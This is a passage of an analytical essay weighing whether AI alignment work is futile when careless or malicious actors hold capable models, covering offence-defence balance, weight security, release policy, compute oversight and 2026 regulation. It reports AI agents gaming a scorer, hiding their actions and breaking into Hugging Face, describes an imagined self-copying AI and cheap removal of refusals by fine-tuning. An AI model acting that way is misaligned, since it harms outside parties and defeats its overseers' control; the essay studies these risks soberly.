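Some invented numbers show how far these interests can diverge. Suppose a defect has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company can lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. If delaying the release to fix the defect costs the company $2 billion, it will make more money by releasing the model as it is, even though the world would be $8 billion better off if the company waited.

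The company's leaders would die with everyone else in a human extinction, so they have a strong reason to be careful if they believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason, and one who thinks a rival will take the same risk next month may see little point in waiting. Competition therefore weakens safeguards most where the danger is disputed and nobody can demonstrate it before release.

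### Less cautious developers

Outsiders know most about the companies that publish most, so there is little evidence about careless developers. Casper's group knew of no developer of a frontier open-weight model, apart from OpenAI, that had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Others may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished results. Z.ai, a developer behind the frontier, has worked on a risk framework, so not all such developers ignore safety.

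Missing safety tests show that a developer has paid little attention to restraints, or to telling the public about them, but not how well its models serve their operators. Customers want agents that follow instructions and don't invent results, so even a developer with no interest in safety would have to work on those things to sell its models. Such developers are therefore likely to make their models reliable in ordinary use, even where nobody asks for refusals, but to neglect failures too rare for customers to see.

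People also disagree about how bad the result would be if someone did leave alignment out. Wiblin says that most people who work on AI safety expect AI systems to acquire goals disastrously unlike our own unless developers work extremely hard to prevent it. Shah told him there is "no particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default. If Shah is right, a careless developer may well get a system that is unreliable but not hostile. But if the majority is right, ordinary commercial pressure will not be enough to ensure alignment, because a system with the wrong goals could satisfy its customers for as long as it had reason to.

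Premise 3 is close to certain for restraints if many actors hold the weights, since some of them will want to remove the restraints. For the properties that serve the operator, its truth depends mainly on whether developers can recognise a model that only appears to have them. Better ways to detect such a model would help selfish developers as well as conscientious ones, so even reckless competitors have some reason to adopt this kind of safety work.

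## Could aligned AI systems hold off one without safeguards?

According to premise 4, one person running a takeover-capable model without safeguards is enough for catastrophe. But other people will have capable models too, and many will be using aligned ones to secure computers, look for intruders and watch for epidemics. Whether they could stop the attacker depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it.

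### The defenders' advantages

If most developers align their models, most of the world's AI chips will run aligned systems. The owners of those systems can buy more chips openly, hire staff and call the police, while a criminal running a system without safeguards has to hide.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that people with aligned AI could gain influence in any way that an equally capable unaligned AI could. If the unaligned system starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources and everyone else can copy its best plan with the other 99 per cent, it should end up with about 1 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that, in certain games, the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could steal it.

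The assumption is more reassuring about a long competition for money and power than about a sudden attack. Defenders can protect their share of the economy by copying an attacker's plan to make money, but releasing a second virus would not protect anyone from the first. Decent people will also refuse to use some strategies, such as blackmailing a government with a plague. And the defenders need an AI that is as capable as the attacker's and does what they want, which may be harder to build.

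In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a version of this argument that doesn't depend on copying. He says the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated. He thinks a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but one among many might not.

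Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and people pursuing neutral aims such as profit. Intelligence helps both attackers and defenders, so he expects the present order to survive as long as defenders have far more of it. He grants that the ratio needed for safety could change, but he thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

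The hardware figures support Barak's view. On Epoch AI's figures, 1 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would equal about 17,000 H100s, more than an intruder with 10,000 rented chips would have. Other companies and governments could add their own chips. But most of OpenAI's chips serve customers or support research, and someone would have to reassign them before they could be used for defence. Barak wants developers to set aside a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power for safety research, monitoring and countermeasures.

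He also thinks detection matters more than prevention. An attacker has to get past a chatbot's refusals only once to get a dangerous answer, but has to escape notice on every attempt. If each step of a 100-step plan carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the plan would stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time. A developer can't watch what its model does on a stranger's computer, but an AI attempting a takeover has to act in the outside world, where banks, network operators and chip suppliers might notice it.

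Barak rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He believes that if aligned superintelligent systems dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. Bostrom assumed that governments have little ability to prevent disasters, and Barak replies that they quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the covid pandemic. One reader objected that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to have risen throughout history, and that superintelligence might make it rise much faster.

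The North Korean example also supports Barak's argument less than he needs it to. Other countries have not removed the danger, because North Korea could still kill millions of people. Its leaders hold back partly because they want to survive and know that their enemies could retaliate. An AI running on rented servers in a dozen countries has no capital city to threaten, and the threat of retaliation may not deter a human operator who is willing to die.

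### Rules that bind only one side

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, is much less hopeful. A catalogue abstract of his *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives several reasons why powerful, well-behaved AI systems might fail to stop dangerous ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems, and the defenders may lack resources. They may also have to stop dangerous systems from ever existing.

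Owners' doubts can delay a guardian AI even if it is trustworthy. If it discovered a dangerous project abroad, it might ask its owners for permission to sabotage the project. An AI planning its own takeover could make the same request, so careful owners would ask for evidence, and the project would continue while they examined it.

According to the same abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society probably won't be enough, and the remaining options are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, build a massive defence system, or rely on a friendly guardian AI that they could not correct or switch off. That last option would leave everyone dependent on the first developer having got the guardian's values right.

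In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) says that Byrnes concentrates on attacks soon after such AI appears, especially attempts to start a nuclear war. Herd considers this scenario less likely than his own because he expects that developers will mostly succeed in making AI follow instructions and that the first groups in control will avoid apocalyptic attacks.

An AI without safeguards can also use methods that defenders can't. In a comment on a series about AGI safety, Ra lists some, including stealing resources, manipulating people with lies, and causing wars, pandemics and blackouts. An AI that has escaped human control also doesn't have to get different groups of people to agree before it acts.

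The essay by otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examines these legal limits in detail. If a defensive AI does what its owners want, the owners answer for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. What it may do then depends on who runs it:

- A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few legal powers outside them.
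- The police have wider powers, but only within their own territory and only once somebody breaks the law.
- An army can act abroad, but the target may treat this as an act of war.
- A secret service can act covertly, with the same danger of escalation if someone finds out.
- An AI that took over the functions of a government could do whatever the constitution allowed, but voters might not accept it.

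An AI that gained power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, could stay beyond the reach of the police. Its owner might also refuse to help stop it, because he wants it to take over or doesn't believe it will. Governments could give defensive systems more freedom, but this might also threaten citizens.

But obeying the law also gives the defender resources. otto.barten and Martin mention money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. The defender can ask a data centre to disconnect a suspicious customer, and the data centre has reason to believe the request is genuine. An outlaw has to forge such a request or break in.

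### How much does the alignment tax matter?

If the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make a system safe, is only money, the defenders' larger resources can cover it. Suppose they have 100 times the attacker's computing power, and their aligned models need twice as much computing to do the same work. They still have 50 times the attacker's effective power. With the same tax, a defender who started with only as much computing power as the attacker would have half the attacker's effective power, too little to hold it off.

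A loss of speed or ability is harder to make up for with more chips. If an attack takes ten minutes and the defender's AI has to wait an hour for a person to approve its response, running a thousand copies of it won't help. More copies also won't help if no aligned model can find the flaw the attacker's model found. Researchers who reduce the alignment tax therefore strengthen the defence, even if careless developers never adopt their methods.

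### Can a single breach defeat the whole defence?

Many people hope to protect themselves with several imperfect defences. This is called the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. An attacker who has to pass four independent defences that each stop 70 per cent of attempts gets through about 0.8 per cent of the time.

otto.barten and Martin point to a weakness, which they call the "single domain theorem". If the attacker can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. Their candidates for such domains include hacking, manipulation and the invention of new weapons. In the example above, an attacker who found a route past three of the four defences would face only one, and his chance of success would rise from 0.8 per cent to 30.

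The theorem is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is over whether success in any single domain is enough. A hacker who shuts down a power grid still has to prevent engineers from restarting it. Someone who persuades a president to sign an order needs other people to carry it out. Most routes to lasting control seem to require success in several domains, which gives defenders several chances to stop the attacker, whereas destruction may require success in only one. The theorem is therefore more worrying if the attacker wants to kill people than if he wants to rule them, although he could also gain control by credibly threatening to kill.

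otto.barten and Martin illustrate the layered defence with an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests and secretly begins to copy itself onto other companies' machines. Outside security systems notice the unusual traffic, other monitors notice the computing it uses, and people isolate it in time. The story shows how layers could work, but its authors chose what the monitors would notice. They conclude that the offence-defence balance remains uncertain, and that humanity could face an existential threat in a world of many AI systems even if alignment succeeds technically.

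### Herd's standoff

In Herd's scenario, alignment works and the danger comes from the people giving the orders. He expects the first AGIs to follow instructions, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and partly because obedience may be easier to build than good values. If nobody stops others from building AGI, more and more people will control systems that can improve themselves. One of them might order his AI to hide, build automated factories in a remote place, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons until it can win. Good network security would not stop this attack, because the attacker would no longer be on the network.

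Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although all would be better off if nobody did. When the game is repeated, players can punish a betrayal in the next round, but Herd's version has no next round because whoever attacks first probably wins.

For decent people, though, it may not be a true prisoner's dilemma, because they would rather live in peace than win a war. Fear could still push them to attack. Suppose a leader values peace at 100, a successful first strike at 60 and suffering one at zero, and thinks each other player has a 5 per cent chance of striking. With nine others, the chance that all of them hold back is 63 per cent, so waiting is worth 63 and she waits. With ten others, waiting is worth slightly less than 60, so she strikes. The figures are invented and assume that a first strike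 always works, but they show how adding players can lead even peaceful ones to attack.

A commenter pointed out a tension between two of Herd's claims. Herd says that the first group to build AGI would struggle to carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive action that stops others from building dangerous AI. He also says that the first to attack will probably win. But to win and keep control, an attacker must be able to stop rivals from building new AI, which is what a pivotal act does.

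Herd accepted that the two require the same capabilities. He replied that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and the worst actor might move first. A good person with a new AGI is unlikely to start by ordering a secret robot army, but someone with selfish plans might not hesitate. After the discussion, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI probably would attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk.

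The objection weakens the futility argument more than it weakens Herd. If the first strong move decides everything, the outcome depends on who has the first capable system and whether that system does what they want. A careful developer's alignment work would then matter more than almost anything a latecomer did. The futility argument would also have to assume that careful developers will always hesitate too long, which may be true but is a claim about politics and character rather than the removal of safeguards.

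Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. He doubts that this could last indefinitely without new ways to cooperate. He hopes the first people to control such systems will declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

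### How risk grows with the number of actors

The formula behind premise 3 can be extended to cover time and defence. Let *p* now be the chance that a given actor, in a given year, makes an attempt that would succeed if nobody resisted. If there are *N* actors and the chances are independent and constant, the risk of at least one such attempt over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *T* is ten years, the risk is about 10 per cent for ten actors and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. If defences stop a share *d* of attempts, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *d*). The table gives the ten-year risk of a successful attempt.

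| Number of actors | No defence | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

A tenfold increase in the number of actors cancels a tenfold improvement in defence. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, a thousand actors pose the same risk as ten actors would without any defence. Risk also accumulates over time, so the 9.5 per cent for a thousand actors becomes 63 per cent over a century. If *p* stays above some fixed level greater than zero, the probability of disaster eventually approaches certainty.

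Neither independence nor a constant *p* is realistic. Actors differ, so an average of 0.1 per cent could mean that 10 of the 1,000 actors each have a 10 per cent chance of making an attempt each year, while the other 990 pose no danger. The undefended risk would still be almost 100 per cent, but identifying those 10 actors would remove it. And if Herd is right that fear of being attacked makes people attack, *p* will rise with *N*.

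The defences may also share a flaw. In the model, defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each one. But suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that they work against everyone and a 1 per cent chance that they work against no one. The risk from a thousand actors would then be about 1 per cent instead of 9.5, but if the defences did fail, even the most incompetent attacker would get through.

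The outcome could depend most on how fast each side learns. With a thousand actors, the model predicts about ten attempts in ten years. If the defenders start with a 1 per cent chance of failure and halve it after each attempt, the total risk is about 2 per cent. If the attackers learn faster and their chance of success doubles from 1 per cent each time, the eighth attempt is certain to succeed. Early attempts may be likely to fail. otto.barten and Martin cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point that an AI expecting to be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. A clumsy early attempt would warn the defenders, provided they survived it and recognised it.

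### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and, it disclosed, had made them less likely to refuse such work, but it had not ordered an attack on anyone.

The test included problems that may have been impossible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, then tried to deceive the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

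The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it with the help of a language model that sorts security warnings, and published an account on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had altered the models the company hosts for the public. It closed the route the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. To find out what had happened, its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

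The defenders at Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but these blocked their requests because the material contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This was a real alignment tax, because safeguards hindered the defender while the attacker worked without the usual refusals. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

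The attack ran for about four days without human direction. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a cybersecurity training organisation, says that Hugging Face afterwards rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell harmless leftovers of the test from real malicious software.

OpenAI says that Hugging Face "detected and contained" the attack, but luck may have played a large part. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. METR and Redwood could not establish why, but thought that OpenAI had probably ended the test runs without realising what the agents were doing. A malicious operator would have kept the agents running.

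The incident shows that a defender can notice an AI attack and investigate it with a model weaker than the best available. It also shows that a leading developer can go a week without noticing that its own agents are attacking another company. In otto.barten and Martin's imaginary case, monitors catch the AI before it does serious harm. In this incident, OpenAI's monitors did not, although Hugging Face's caught the intrusion.

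The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their target was a company, not an army or a government. Nobody knows how they would have fared against defenders who expected them and were ready to cut off their computing power. But in pursuing that narrow goal, they concealed their actions, divided up the work and attacked an outside company, so an AI could become a serious opponent without aiming to rule the world.

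The attack also weakens the assumption that having many AI systems means having many defenders. Hundreds of agents joined it, most often because they were also trying to learn how to trick the scoring program. If defensive systems are copies of the same model or share a hidden fault, they may join an attack instead of resisting it. This is more worrying if, as Hubinger expects, advanced systems will be similarly aligned.

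Using AI to watch other AI has limits too. Kahn reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, found that AI analyses of the agents' records often missed important details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators had to use these analyses because there was too much material for people to read. Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI makes an investigation much faster, but Greenblatt's suggests that people still have to check the results.

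In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warned better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

### Software and disease

otto.barten and Martin rate cyber conflict as moderately favourable to the attacker and biological conflict as strongly so. They used AI to help write their essay and call the ratings speculative, but there are good reasons to expect biology to be harder to defend.

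A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every user. Hugging Face found its intruder, closed the way in and rebuilt many machines within days. AI can also search for flaws before an attacker does, or help prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaws. The weak point is often the delay before people install a fix, which is why GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

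A patient can't be wiped and reinstalled like a computer, so defenders have to detect a new disease, develop a treatment or vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The first covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. AI may greatly shorten the design stage, but it can do less to speed up manufacturing and clinical trials. otto.barten and Martin also mention vaccines that spread from person to person, though they doubt whether these would be legal or acceptable.

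There is also much less evidence from 2026 about biology, and more of it concerns attack than defence. Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons, but this doesn't show that a novice could succeed. There has been no public test of AI-assisted biological defence comparable to the attack on Hugging Face.

A biological attack gives defenders opportunities that a software attack doesn't. The attacker needs materials, equipment and someone to do the laboratory work, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order. An AI with no robots would need human helpers, any of whom might reveal the plan.

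A pandemic would also be a poor way for an AI to take control if it still depended on people to run power stations and repair its chips. A person who used an AI to start a pandemic might catch the disease. One system without safeguards seems most likely to cause mass death through a biological attack, but mass death would not by itself give anyone control of the survivors.

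## Could governments and developers stop dangerous models from spreading?

Whether many actors will come to hold takeover-capable models (premise 2) depends partly on future decisions by developers and governments. Developers choose whether to publish weights and how well to guard them, and governments can restrict who trains large models. But an actor who finds one route closed will try the next easiest, so even a measure that works as intended may do little to stop models from spreading.

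### Guarding the weights

A developer who keeps a model private has to keep thieves out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually defeat:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking groups.
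5. Those groups' top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

They judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

At the higher levels, few employees can access the weights, the hardware keeps them encrypted as far as possible, and the data centre limits how much data can leave. That limit works because a model's answers take up far less space than the model. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens of text a second, about 4 megabytes, and its outgoing link can carry no more than that. Copying the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 through the link would take 35 hours even if the link carried no answers to customers. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the link to avoid notice would need almost five months.

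Insiders are harder to stop, because someone has to maintain the machines, and an outsider can bribe or threaten that person. Strict security also slows research, so a company in a close race has a reason to delay adopting it.

Even perfect security only delays access to a model's capabilities. As long as open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, someone who fails to steal a model can soon download one that is about as good. The value of guarding weights therefore depends on what other developers publish.

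### Deciding what to publish

A developer can prevent downloads of its own model by not publishing the weights, and it can still publish them later. Because publication can't be undone, Tse and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 risk framework for open-weight models that developers should set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one. They also want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do with further training.

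The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model capable of takeover would presumably be red. If a developer discovers this capability only after publication, it cannot fix the problem itself and has to hope that hosting websites, software companies and governments can limit the damage.

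Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a programming interface, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gave defenders a head start, but it only delayed attackers' access to a model that could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

Toh and Jain would go further and not let anyone download a frontier model. They propose three tiers. Anyone could download small models for learning. Stronger models for research would require registration and monitoring, with stricter rules for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the developer could cut off their access. A model that can acquire resources or alter its own deployment would move towards the top tier even if its test scores were modest. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators,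 such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers because nobody checks a developer's grading of its own model.

Without common rules, the most permissive developer determines which models become available. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

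Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each new model with what people can already obtain, so that a release well below the frontier needs only light checks. But every release raises the baseline for the next. If each one adds 5 per cent to the existing danger, fifteen releases double it, even though each looked acceptable at the time. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

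### What restriction would cost

Some research on alignment and how models work internally requires the weights. Hossain and colleagues could test tampering attacks on 21 models only because developers had published the weights, and Hugging Face's investigators turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help. Tse and colleagues add that people can run open-weight models where data must stay on site, and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

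Few of these uses need a takeover-capable model, and trusted researchers could study one on the developer's premises. The argument about power is harder to answer. If only three companies have such models and one company's leaders order its model to seize power, hardly anyone else could resist. Publishing the weights would give other people the same model.

Publishing a model would not give those who download it the chips to run it, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud facilities with suitable chips. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies of a published model. Publication would therefore spread the ability to do harm with a few copies much more evenly than the ability to resist an attacker running millions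 of copies.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. Researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Gomes also thinks restriction would drive people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unauthorised software, where nobody can supervise them.

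Closed models do have this weakness, but as Toh and Jain point out, a company that hosts a model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer. The attacker never gets the weights, so he loses the altered model along with his account.

His evidence that restriction leads people to hide their use is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing frontier weights, because people would then need another source of equally good models. They have one today, since developers in several countries compete to publish, and a ban in one country would leave foreign models easy to download. This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but it doesn't make publishing a takeover-capable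 model any safer.

### Watching the chips

Governments can monitor training from scratch more easily than other routes to a dangerous model, because it needs a large computing facility. They could require developers to report training runs above a certain size, cloud companies to identify their customers, and chip makers to record where their products go. Inspectors could then compare these records with satellite images and electricity use.

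Regulators usually define size by the number of operations. Under the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Gomes adds that the European Commission uses 10^23 as a rough indication that a model is general-purpose at all. At the chip speeds and prices used earlier for Grok 4, the amounts compare like this:

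| Activity | Operations | H100 chips and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 for 145 days | $700 million |
| Training at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 100,000 for 3 days | $14 million |
| Training at the EU's general-purpose threshold | 10^23 | 1,000 for 3 days | $140,000 |
| Removing a model's refusals | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1 for 4 days | $200 |

Removing a model's refusals takes about 70,000 times less computing than the systemic-risk threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold enough to cover removal, but the world's 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents could complete about 3 to 4 million jobs of that size every day, and the regulator would have to tell which ones were dangerous. Training a model to comply with harmful requests involves the same kind of calculation as training it to answer in Welsh, but with different examples.

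EU law has a related gap. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to qualify.

Compute oversight is more likely to work against someone who tries to run a stripped model on a large scale. By one of the earlier estimates, 30,000 agents would need about 2,000 H100s. A cloud company could notice a new customer who wanted that many, though the customer might split the order among several companies or use an ordinary business as a front.

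Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less effective. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with fewer than 10^25 operations in less than two years. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each reduction covers more harmless projects.

Smuggled chips are more useful for running a model than for training one. At about $30,000 per chip, a smuggler could buy roughly 5,000 H100s for $160 million. Repeating the Grok 4 training run on them would take eight years, but they might be enough to run tens of thousands of copies of a stolen model.

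Gomes would rather build oversight into the hardware. Chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of their work and block large uncertified jobs. He admits such a system would have to deal with the millions of chips already in use and protect civil liberties. Even a perfect record of a short fine-tuning job wouldn't show whether the job had removed a safeguard unless someone also examined the data.

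### An agreement to stop

An international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development would block every route by which takeover-capable models could spread, because no developer would have one to publish or lose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, has proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research towards superintelligence.

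The ban on research exists because better training methods would eventually let developers train a takeover-capable model within any fixed limit on training runs. Inspectors can't easily detect a new method, since it may begin as a few pages of mathematics. But researchers need chips to test it, and final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research computing. An agreement that restricted experiments as well as final runs would probably slow improvements in training methods.

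Governments would also have to believe that their rivals had stopped. Whether a government cheats depends partly on whether its leaders think anyone could control a superintelligent system. If they don't, they gain nothing by building one in secret. But leaders who expect theirs to obey would find a secret project most attractive once everyone else had stopped. The parties would therefore need inspections that could find a hidden data centre before it finished a training run, and an agreed response if they found one.

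A halt would not remove models that developers had already published, so it would protect people only if it began before anyone published a model capable of takeover. Political support for a halt is limited. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called in November 2026 for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. It also reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI.

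### Law and diplomacy in December 2026

No law or agreement in force in December 2026 aims directly at stopping takeover-capable models from spreading. Four measures come closest.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers | Does it limit the spread of models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on companies that offer models in the EU | Testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the largest models | Partly: developers must guard against theft, and the Commission can restrict a model |
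| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies' controls over their own models | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Binding | Computing power for companies from China and other listed countries | Partly: it makes training and large-scale use harder for those companies |
| US-China AI dialogue | Political understanding | Warnings about incidents, and exchanges on testing | No |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recall works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for published weights. The Act doesn't ban developers from publishing weights, and a thief or a secret government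 laboratory won't report its models to the Commission.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026. Each company promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the promises concern whether a company's technology behaves as intended. None of the four promises restricts the publication of weights or deals with their theft, and the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models did not sign.

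The chip rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued it to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will give a company based in China, Russia, Iran or another listed country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 chips, a company would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, but could remove a model's refusals in about eight minutes. The rule also applies when somebody else uses rented chips to train models for such a company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*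 (2026).

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also selects companies by nationality, so Chinese developers need a licence and American ones don't, regardless of how careful they are.

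The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this.

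A warning channel could help the American and Chinese governments contain a stolen or runaway model, and shared tests might eventually help them agree on which models nobody should publish. Neither government has yet promised to limit training or release. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the American companies' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

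### Does regulation matter more than alignment?

Dynomight's story of a careful builder and a sloppy one suggests that bad actors do make safety work futile, because the careful builder's discoveries can't force the sloppy one to use them, while a law might. However, as long as the total risk is small, it is roughly *N* × *p*, the number of actors times each one's chance of causing a catastrophe. Regulating who may hold a model mainly lowers *N*, and alignment work mainly lowers *p*, so halving either one halves the risk.

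Regulation is more useful than alignment when alignment can't lower *p*, as with a malicious operator. Limiting how many people can get a dangerous model is one of the few things that would reduce the risk from such operators.

Developers whom the law allows to continue could still lose control of their own systems. To lower that risk, a regulator would need to know which systems were safe. Özcan and colleagues want "demonstrated safety" to determine how openly a developer may release a model, but somebody still has to invent a test that a deceptive model can't pass. Even after a halt, developers would need a way to make their systems safe.

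Regulation also depends on governments, which have so far chosen mostly voluntary or narrow measures, whereas a developer can do alignment work without waiting for a law. The more effectively governments restrict models capable of takeover, the more power the remaining holders have. A treaty that allowed only two governments to hold such models would keep them from most careless and malicious actors, but everyone else would depend on the intentions of the officials in charge.

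## Could safety work make matters worse if others can undo or misuse it?

Some critics go further than the futility argument and think careful developers are doing harm. Safety work can make AI more profitable, so that companies build powerful systems sooner, and it can make those systems more useful to whoever controls them. Whether the harm outweighs the benefits depends on the kind of safety work and on what developers would have done without it.

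### Bringing the danger forward

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether a person or the system itself uses that power. His case against much alignment work has four steps:

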